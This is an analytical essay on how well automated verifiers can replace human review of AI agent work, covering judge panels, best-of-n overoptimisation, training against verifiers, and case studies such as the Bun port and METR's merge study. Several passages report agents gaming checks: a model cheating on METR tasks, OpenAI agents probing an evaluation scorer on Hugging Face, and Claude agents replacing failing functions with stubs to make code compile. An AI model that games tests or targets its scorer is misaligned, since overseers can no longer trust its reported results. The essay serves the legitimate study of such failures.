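Asking more judges, or asking one judge more often, removes random errors but not errors that recur. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. If the judges' errors were independent, six or more would accept the same wrong answer only 14 percent of the time, even if each judge accepted half of all wrong answers. On Iyengar's data, a panel that requires six acceptances out of eight would have an f of one third. At p = 0.5, its precision could not exceed 75 percent, even if it accepted every correct answer.

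Iyengar also shows that more votes can lower precision when voting raises the false-accept rate f by a larger factor than the true-accept rate t. As with votes on answers, more votes make the more likely verdict more certain, so a large panel will almost always accept a wrong run that a single vote accepts more than half the time.

For example, suppose each vote accepts a correct run with probability 0.9. A third of the wrong runs look convincing, and each vote accepts them with probability 0.7. The other wrong runs never pass. The table gives the results at p = 0.5, assuming votes on the same run are independent.

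| Votes | t | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 23.3% | 79.4% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 30.0% | 76.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 33.3% | 75.0% |

If each vote instead accepted the convincing runs with probability 0.4, precision would rise from 87 percent towards 100 percent as votes were added. Whether to add votes therefore depends on how many wrong runs a majority of votes would accept, which a user can measure on old tasks with known answers. Kwok and colleagues found that their gains shrank as they added readings, and attribute this to biases that recur on the harder examples.

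Judges may also favour text written by their own model. Sun and colleagues list this self-preference among the known weaknesses of AI judges, along with sensitivity to presentation and to the order of candidates. Self-preference should do little harm when all runs come from one model, because every run gets the same advantage. It matters more when runs come from different models, or when the system accepts any run above a fixed pass mark, because an agent that checks its own work could then accept more of its own mistakes.

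One response is to combine verifiers that fail in different ways. Weaver, a method that Sun and colleagues cite, merges the signals of several weak verifiers into one score. Unlike a simple vote, this score can give more weight to the more informative signals. Suppose one verifier has a t of 0.9 and an f of 0.3, and another has a t of 0.5 and an f of 0.05. If the first accepts a run, the odds that the run is correct triple. If the second accepts it, they rise tenfold, so its acceptance is much stronger evidence even though it rejects half of all correct runs. If their errors are independent and both accept, the precision at p = 0.5 is 97 percent.

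Different kinds of verifiers are more likely to make independent errors than several judges reading the same text. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a simple combination of model-written tests and rubrics could select better than either alone. But combining verifiers doesn't always help. On GPQA, the combined score that Iyengar tested did worse than AI judges.

Another response is to change what the judges see. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, every judge that reads the report has the same reason to accept the patch. Raghavendra and colleagues gave their graders only the problem, the rubric and the final patch, because earlier research had found that an agent's recorded reasoning can sway a verifier. This removes the agent's claims, but the grader still has to read the code to work out what it would do.

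Running code gives information that is hard to get by reading it. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares how well agents repair the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with and without the ability to run code. The paper's own model, SWE-HERO-32B, solved 62.2 percent of the tasks when it could run code and 57.7 percent when it could not. For the stronger model MiniMax-M2.5, the figures were 80.2 and 69.5 percent. These agents were writing repairs, not checking them, but a judge that only reads a patch also lacks the information that running the code provides.

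### Checking claims by running things

Agent-as-a-Verifier, the system that found the faulty eigenvalue program, tries to base its verdict on checks it has carried out. It receives the task, the log of the run, the agent's final answer and a copy of the files the agent left behind. A language model plays six separate roles in the checking, none of which can declare a run correct by itself, and an ordinary program combines their results.

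The system first turns the run into a graph of claims. For the web shop, the agent's claims might be that it found the function that adds the tax twice and that the existing tests still pass. The last claim is always that the delivered work does what the task required. Links show which claims depend on others, and each statement about a past action points to an entry in the log.

Another role then lists the conditions that would establish each claim, called obligations. It writes the final claim's obligations from the task description and basic information about the starting files. It never sees the agent's answer or log, so the agent can't persuade it to settle for an easier goal. An obligation for the web shop might be that an order with two address changes includes the tax once. A critic looks for cases where incorrect work would meet every obligation or correct work would fail one. If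 the critic's objection still stands after several rounds of revision, the claim remains unverified.

One role proposes a way to check each obligation, another carries out the check, and a third reviews the result. Some obligations require evidence from the delivered files, not just the log of what the agent did. A check can show that the condition holds, that it fails, or that it can't be tested in the available environment. Crashes and timeouts never count as evidence in the run's favour.

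The program then gives the run one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every obligation holds, with conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every obligation holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Some obligations hold and the system could not test the others |
| Unverified | A check failed to finish, or the only evidence is the log |
| Refuted | A check showed conclusively that the work breaks a requirement |

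A mistake in the agent's reasoning doesn't lead to a refutation if the delivered work meets its own obligations. Among several runs, the system chooses the one with the best verdict. If no verdict is high enough, a user can choose none and pass the task to a person.

Sun and colleagues tested selection on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, using five recorded runs per task from the data released with LLM-as-a-Verifier. Every run was correct on 50 tasks and none was correct on three, so the choice of verifier mattered only on the other 36.

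| Verifier | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Coverage | 86 | 36 |

Agent-as-a-Verifier's six-task advantage in the same-model comparison is probably overstated. GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't provide token probabilities, so LLM-as-a-Verifier had to use ordinary scores and lost its most distinctive feature. The DeepSeek version had the probabilities and came within about two tasks of Agent-as-a-Verifier. The scoring rule also favours a system that produces ties, because Sun and colleagues count a task as solved if any of the runs tied for first place is correct. If two runs tie and one is wrong, a user who receives one at random will get the wrong one half the time.

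They also criticise LLM-as-a-Verifier because 77 percent of its scores on these mixed tasks fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The formula may explain some of this clustering, since run scores limited to between 0 and 1 can only produce preferences between 0.27 and 0.73. A narrow spread doesn't by itself mean the ranking is poor. The more useful difference is that a failed check shows the user what is wrong with a run, while a score of 0.48 doesn't.

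Agent-as-a-Verifier's errors on six of the 36 mixed tasks had three causes. On two tasks, it accepted a wrong run because it relied on something the agent had produced. In one of these, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the verifier checked the answer against the agent's own repaired copy. On two others, it rejected the only correct run because it read a requirement too literally. One of those tasks named three software libraries that the program could use, and the verifier rejected a correct program for also importing `sys`, a standard part of Python. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks, in one case because they needed an image-segmentation model that the test environment couldn't run.

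A stronger model fixes some of these errors. Sun and colleagues repeated selected cases with GPT-5.6 Terra in every role. In one, the agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and report the fifth. GPT-5.6 Luna verified a wrong answer because it accepted the agent's recorded ranking as correct. Terra limited its verdict to what the log and files showed, and returned a partial one. But both models wrongly verified the database recovery and wrongly rejected the program that imported `sys`. In both cases they misunderstood what would count as proof, and a second judge with the same misunderstanding would not have caught the mistakes.

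The test measured how well the system selects a run, not how reliable its verdicts are. Anyone who wants to stop reviewing work also needs to know what share of verified runs is wrong. The count of correct selections doesn't show this, because it includes runs that won with a weaker verdict and runs from the 50 tasks on which any choice was right.

The same system can check claims while the agent is still working and send back any counterexample it finds. This raised the number of tasks solved from 63 to 73 of 87 on Terminal-Bench, from 8 to 11 of 12 on FrontierMath, and from 37 to 45 of 50 in computer security. On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier refuted the answer by analysis, and the agent corrected it. Each version of the agent attempted each task once, and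 Sun and colleagues have not compared the system with a plain agent given the same amount of computing.

In the selection test, a run took about three minutes and cost two cents to generate, but checking it took tens of minutes. LLM-as-a-Verifier, by contrast, needs about five comparisons per task, each lasting a few seconds. The agent could make perhaps ten more short runs in the time it takes to check one, but those would also need checking. The delay is easier to justify when a person would otherwise spend an hour on the review.

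## When agents and selection exploit the verifier

Suppose a test of the web shop's verifier on old patches gives a true-accept rate t of 0.9 and a false-accept rate f of 0.01. At a success rate p of 0.5, the precision limit is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.005), or 98.9 percent. If f later rises to 0.05, the limit falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or 94.7 percent, and wrong deliveries rise from 11 to 53 in a thousand. The shop may well not notice, because the share of runs the verifier accepts rises only from 45.5 to 47.5 percent.

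A verifier's false-accept rate can change even if the verifier stays the same, because the rate depends on what kind of wrong runs it receives. Selecting the top-scoring run favours wrong runs that the verifier scores too highly. Training against a verifier makes an agent produce more of whatever passes. An agent may also cheat on purpose during a run.

### Picking the highest score

A verifier's score is partly quality and partly error, and the highest of many scores usually belongs to a run whose error raised its score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, error accounts on average for half of the gap between the highest score and the mean. The highest of seven scores is then on average 1.9 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but that run's true quality is only about 1.0 above it. With a thousand runs, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3.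 As the number of runs grows, the highest score overstates quality by more, but the true quality of the selected run still rises.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that selecting from more answers can lead to a worse choice. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, used them to select the best of n answers, and checked the gold score of each selected answer. As n grew, the gold score rose and then declined.

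They measured the amount of selection by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of single answers. If u is an answer's rank by score, from 0 to 1, a single answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected answers gives

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.1 for seven runs, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) presents it as an upper bound and points out that selection can only return something the original model already produces. A flaw that occurs in one run in a thousand therefore reaches the user in at most 0.7 percent of deliveries when n is seven. With a thousand runs, the flaw appears at least once 63 percent of the time, and if it earns a top score, a flawed run will probably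 be selected.

Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score as

R = d(α − βd),

which peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this curve from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Making the model that wrote the answers larger left the peak at almost the same divergence.

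Four years later, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each reward model's highest gold score across all values of n. This peak score grew roughly as √(log M), though log M fitted almost as well in several cases. Under either fit, the amount of useful selection grows only slowly with more training data.

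### Whether the decline persists

Recent evidence is mixed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with known answers, using public data with 32 answers per problem. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, all involving the short Python problems of MBPP+, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average answer. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell 5.9 points by n = 32. With three others it fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points, so picking an answer at random would have been better. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, which shows that a large reward model can also fail in this way.

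Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider the problem more common. They scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six reward models. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. With few runs the average matters most, and with many runs the spread does. If both kinds of score follow bell curves, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

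n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ is the mean score, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. With a gap of 1 between the means and 0.5 between the standard deviations, n* is about 7. If the gap between the means is 2, it is about 3,000.

The two studies can be reconciled because Gui and colleagues had 32 answers per problem to choose from, while Yano and colleagues had thousands. A fault confined to the top tenth of a percent of scores would rarely show up among 32 answers. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show that a reward model is safe beyond the number of answers tested. For someone making seven runs, their result is reassuring about mathematics but worrying about code, which many agents produce.

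### Limiting the damage from selection

The simplest remedy is to make fewer runs. Gui and colleagues capped n wherever the top scores looked bad, using half of their data to choose the cap and the other half to test it. On the six bad combinations, the cap scored 9.2 points higher than always using 32 answers. Across all 65 combinations, it gained 0.85 points. For the three reward models that did harm from the start, the right cap is one, which means not using the reward model.

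Soft selection picks a run at random, with probability proportional to exp(b × score), so that no single overestimated score determines the choice. With a large b, it becomes ordinary best-of-n selection. On the same six combinations, a rank-based version gained as much as the cap. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice. No single setting was best on both of the paper's measures for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

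Yano and colleagues' rule needs no known answers. It fits two bell curves to the scores so far, assumes that the higher-scoring one belongs to the correct answers, and stops once n reaches the estimated n*. Where accuracy would have declined, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n selection and used fewer runs. But it never stops before 32 runs, so it can't help a system that makes seven, and it relies on correct answers scoring higher.

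Other selection rules penalise unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the performance of ordinary best-of-n selection on grade-school mathematics rose and then fell as n grew, while a more pessimistic rule kept improving. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), the rule penalises outputs that the original model was unlikely to write, and its performance doesn't fall as n grows.

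These rules all keep extra runs from doing harm, but they add no information about which run is correct. If a verifier's highest-scoring runs are correct 90 percent of the time, none of these rules will raise that to 99 percent. A verifier that only accepts or rejects avoids the decline on a single task, because its f is the same for every run as long as the agent doesn't change.

### Training against the verifier

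In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and each update makes the agent more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. Aouad and colleagues use an idealised version, in which training multiplies the probability of every run by exp(b × score) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the verifier only passes or fails runs, this raises the probability of every passing run by the same factor, whether the run is right or wrong.

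Suppose an agent starts with p = 0.5, the verifier accepts every correct run, and f is 10 percent. Training then continues until only 4.5 percent of runs fail.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 50% | 86.8% |
| Wrong runs that pass | 5% | 8.7% |
| Wrong runs that fail | 45% | 4.5% |
| False-accept rate f | 10% | 66% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The agent is much better, but the precision of best-of-n selection has not improved, because training has already removed most of the wrong runs that the verifier could catch. Combining the new success rate with the old f would give a misleading estimate of 98.5 percent. It is worth keeping a good verifier out of training, since a second verifier that accepted every correct run and only 10 percent of the wrong runs that still pass would raise precision to 99 percent.

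This example is kinder than real training, because it only changes how often the agent does things it already did. Reinforcement learning can also lead to behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced. Gao and colleagues found that training moved the model much further from its starting point than selection did for a similar gain, and fitted a different curve to it:

R = d(α − β log d).

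At the same score from the small reward model, the results of training and best-of-n selection looked more alike, and training reached the higher peak in gold score. Penalizing training for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping it early.

Some methods train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the same type of curve fits their results when GPT-4 judges the answers. Models easily learn to make answers too long, but correcting for length didn't eliminate the over-optimisation.

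Gao and colleagues treated training and selection as alternatives, as did Aouad and colleagues. Neither study shows how much worse a verifier gets at selection after a real agent has trained against it, so the 66 percent in the table illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate.

### Cheating during a run

The false accepts discussed so far can all happen without the agent trying to deceive the verifier. But an agent can also look for a way to be accepted without doing the task. If f is 1 percent for ordinary wrong runs, and 4 percent of wrong runs contain a cheat that always passes, f rises to about 5 percent, which accounts for the entire increase in the web shop example.

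When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours |
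| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

The trade publication R&D World reports a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle figure, and METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the runs throws away data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. The lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, and its access to the model's raw reasoning helps with this. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

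The 270-hour figure is closest to what a user who completely trusted an automatic scorer would measure, and it is about 24 times the figure from METR's usual rule. R&D World reports that discarding the cheating runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks. If agents cheat more on tasks they can't finish honestly, f will be highest where correct runs are rare. On a task the agent never solves, the chance that seven runs deliver a wrong result is 6.8 percent at f = 0.01 and 30 percent at f = 0.05.

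Agents can target the scorer itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### How much the countermeasures help

Keeping tests hidden stops an agent from writing code to fit them, but it doesn't fix gaps in what the tests check. Stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests. Hidden tests also lose their value if developers train the agent on the results, because it can learn what passes without reading the tests. None of the studies above compares the same tests hidden and visible, so they don't show how much hiding the tests helps.

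One experiment indirectly measures the effect of isolating a verifier. Sun and colleagues' system, which sets its final requirements without the agent's account, chose correctly on six more of the 36 mixed tasks than a same-model judge that read the log. The system also runs its own checks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from isolation. The isolation was also incomplete. The roles that ran checks worked in a sandbox without network access, but only prompt instructions limited which tools each role could use.

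An agent is also no longer isolated from the verifier once it receives the verifier's objections. Sun and colleagues deliberately sent an agent back to work, up to three times, if it tried to stop without the verifier's approval. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks that it had failed without the verifier, and failed six that it had solved alone. The official tests determined these results, so the net gain doesn't depend on the verifier's approval. But after an agent has revised its work until a verifier approves, that verifier is less useful as a final check, and a user would want a different one.

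Using a different model as the checker should reduce self-preference and shared mistakes, but there is little evidence that it improves selection. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the DeepSeek version of LLM-as-a-Verifier judged its own model's runs and still beat the version that used GPT-5.6 Luna as an outside judge. The DeepSeek version also had the better scoring method, so the result shows only that changing the model doesn't always make up for a weaker scoring method, not that self-checking is better.

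Users who measure f again after every model change can see when to stop relying on the old figure, though measuring doesn't lower f. The change can be large, since Iyengar found a twentyfold difference in f between two models. Gui and colleagues found that the risk depends on which answering model is paired with which reward model, so a verifier that worked with the last agent needs a new test with the next. Their 9.2-point gain from capping n is the closest thing to a measured benefit, and it came from checking the reward model against known answers.

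To show with 95 percent confidence that f is below 1 percent, a user needs about 300 wrong runs, none of which passes the verifier. That takes around 600 runs on tasks with known answers at p = 0.5 and 3,000 at p = 0.9, so the check needs more runs as agents improve. The user also has to identify the wrong runs without relying on the verifier, and can't use the same tests for this if the new agent trained on them.

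## Which kinds of work have a good enough verifier

Collecting 300 wrong runs, and being sure that they are wrong, is practical for bug fixes but hopeless for research papers that take an expert days to judge. Whether an organisation can drop the reviewer therefore depends on the kind of work. Five conditions matter:

1. Someone can write down the requirement before the work starts.
2. Checking a run costs little compared with doing the work.
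3. The verifier rarely accepts wrong runs, and someone has measured how rarely.
4. The agent can repeat the task from a fresh start.
5. People can undo an error that the verifier misses.

A web shop can require each order to include tax exactly once, however often the customer changes the address, and a program can check this. It can't write a similar rule for a persuasive sales brochure, because a program has no definite test for "persuasive". If a requirement is incomplete, a verifier can enforce it perfectly and still pass work that nobody wants.

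The cost of checking includes the cost of building the verifier. If a verifier costs B to build and serves m tasks, and each of n checks costs v, it is cheaper than a reviewer who costs h per task when

B/m + nv < h.

Suppose writing the address test takes an hour and reading a patch takes 20 minutes. For a single bug, review is faster. But if the shop runs the same test on every later change to its checkout, the test saves time overall from the fourth change, ignoring the computing.

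A verifier whose f nobody has measured may be good enough, but a user has no grounds for relying on it.

An agent that gets only one run at a task can still have a precise verifier. At p = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the verifier would accept about 45 percent of runs, and the other 55 percent of tasks would go to a person. Having only one run therefore takes more human time but doesn't make the accepted work less reliable. Irreversible errors are a more serious problem, because even 99 percent precision lets through ten errors in every thousand deliveries. That could mean ten refunds for the web shop, but ten wrong prescriptions for a hospital.

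The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and several depend on details that follow.

| Kind of work | Requirement written beforehand | Cheap to check | False accepts rare and measured | Repeatable | Errors can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a Lean proof | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Yes, once formalised | Practically none for the formal statement | Yes | Mostly |
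| Mathematics in prose | Yes | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Software port with a large test suite | Mostly | Yes | Not measured | Yes | Mostly, before release |
| Bug fixes | Partly | Yes, if tests exist | Measured, not rare | Yes | Usually |
| Customer service and computer use | Partly | Yes | Not measured in live use | In simulation | Sometimes |
| Clinical records | Partly | Partly | No | In simulation | Often not |
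| Professional documents | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Until someone acts on them |
| Research | No | No | No | Yes, at a high cost | Until others build on it |

### Formal mathematics

Mathematics with machine-checked proofs comes closest to meeting all five conditions. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

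The groups don't match the problems one to one, but these figures suggest a success rate of around one in ten. At p = 0.1, 99 percent precision requires a t/f of 891. None of the AI judges or model-written tests described above comes near that, but a proof checker can reach it because its f is practically zero.

Lean proofs covered only about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and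 affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI says in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts.

Three withdrawals in 722 is 0.4 percent, but that counts only the errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

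Formalising a proof is now quick enough to be routine for some results. A month earlier, the same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint reports that finding the solution took 88 hours and that formalising and verifying it took 17 more, so checking added about a fifth to the time. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* still described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review. By August, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean, and it took responsibility for their correctness.

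A Lean proof guarantees only the statement in the Lean file. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Someone who needs only the theorem can use the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's argument is relying on prose that no program has checked.

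Specialists therefore still examine results that have passed Lean. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly an algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. It published the argument in prose and in Lean. According to Inc. Russia, three complexity theorists are checking it. Two of them helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they are unusually well placed to tell whether the Lean version states it correctly.

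### A software port with a large test suite

In ordinary software, moving a program to another programming language is close to the best case for automated verification, because the old program defines what the new one must do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a port of Bun, a popular set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, wanted to move it from Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rules out many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes and leaks.

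The old code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to port it. One engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once completed the port in 11 days, for about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is an interested party.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language of the program they test, so the same suite could check the old version and the new one. On one platform the suite has 60,624 tests, which make 1.39 million checks. Sumner also had at least two more copies of Claude review each change. These reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

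The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When they were told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

He merged the new code after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running. Users and developers have since found 19 regressions (faults that the old version didn't have), or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code. The team has fixed them all.

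In one case, an instruction ran in every build of the Zig program, but Rust dropped it from release builds, so a feature that reloads web pages during development broke only in the version people install. In another, an agent left in a temporary value that lowered the maximum number of long filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit some real projects exceeded.

The test suite falsely accepted the port if the new program must behave exactly like the old one. By a practical standard the port was a success, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. For a delivery this large, the number and severity of the remaining faults matter more than a single verdict of correct or wrong. The team could also tolerate missed faults because merging the code didn't release it, so users could try a preview version and the developers had time to make repairs.

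During the port, the agents revised their work until the tests passed. This differs from best-of-n selection because the tests guided the work as well as checking it. The port also involved human review. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, read much of the new code beside the old, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. After the merge, the team added a program that feeds random input to Bun's parsers around the clock. It has led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude writes and people review.

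### Bug fixes and METR's merge study

A bug fix can't be checked against the old program, which has the bug, and the tests may cover only part of the repair. In a March 2026 study, METR used a standard closer to ordinary practice by asking whether a project's maintainers would merge the patch.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in the benchmark: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Without knowing whether a person or an AI had written a patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

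Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided every acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Models scored an average of 24 points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

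Dividing by the baseline assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accept 10 percent of bad patches, a 34 percent acceptance rate means that 41 percent of the patches are good, rather than 50. The baseline also comes from 47 patches, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the same model's adjusted score could be anywhere from 42 to 62 percent. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but it doesn't undermine the main result.

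Measured against the maintainers' decisions, the tests have a precision of about one half. Running an agent more times and delivering a patch that passes won't raise the success rate above about one half. METR also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50 percent horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers, though METR warns that these estimates extend beyond the range of the data.

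#### Why maintainers rejected the patches

METR sorted the rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code, failure to fix the problem, and a remainder with no recorded reason. Code quality covers wordy code and disregard for a project's standards. Many rejected patches didn't fix the bug at all, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

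The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

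Overly strict reviewers don't seem to explain the gap. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainers judged it more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 percent of the human patches met this standard, but the AI models' scores were still about half their scores on the tests.

#### What the study leaves open

Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the maintainers comment, so METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the code quality problems.

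The review also differed from normal practice. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks and might have recognised some of the old human patches, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI patches. The three projects are a quarter of those in the benchmark, and the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and The Decoder notes that much of the enthusiasm for AI coding concerns later models. It also quotes study co-author Joel Becker, who expects even large gaps to close quickly as capabilities double every few months. METR's data can't confirm this. Scores based on maintainers' judgments rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on the tests, which would mean the gap is widening, but the difference is barely significant and mostly disappears among models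 that led the field at release.

The verifier could include some of the maintainers' standards. A program can enforce formatting rules, and a rubric can cover a project's conventions. Until someone measures how well these checks predict a maintainer's decision, passing the tests is good evidence that a patch deserves a review but weak evidence that it can be merged without one.

### Work that leaves a record

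An agent that changes a customer's booking or adds an appointment to a calendar app leaves an entry in a database. A verifier can read that entry without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its own verifier for such tasks. Before deployment, the model reads the company's policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools, then writes one to three AI judges. One judge might check the final state, and another might check whether the agent changed anything it shouldn't have. Some judges can veto an attempt alone. After each attempt, ordinary software reads the relevant records and passes them to the judges. If the first attempt fails, the agent tries once more with an explanation of what went wrong. If neither attempt passes, the system keeps the first unless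 the second scores clearly higher.

Asgari and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.5 on one benchmark that simulates customer service and another that simulates everyday apps. It did better than the same agent without a verifier, even though it had no examples with known answers. When the researchers removed one component at a time, only removing the checked second attempt lowered the score in all five repetitions. The judges were conservative, which suits this system because a wrong rejection leads to one more attempt, while a wrong acceptance reaches the customer. The judges still sometimes kept the worse of two attempts.

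The final state doesn't record everything that matters. For example, an agent can enter the right refund but tell the customer the wrong date for it. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI judges often accepted failed web tasks, and in which judges missed faults in the process that didn't show in the outcome. Repeating a task is also easier in a simulation than in live service, where the customer has already read what the agent wrote in its first attempt.

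Even when a verifier can read the final state, an agent can produce too few correct runs to select from. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found 50 percent time horizons on visual computer use that were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks, even though the benchmarks could score the results automatically. Those figures are well out of date, and METR found that computer use was improving at a similar rate to the other tasks.

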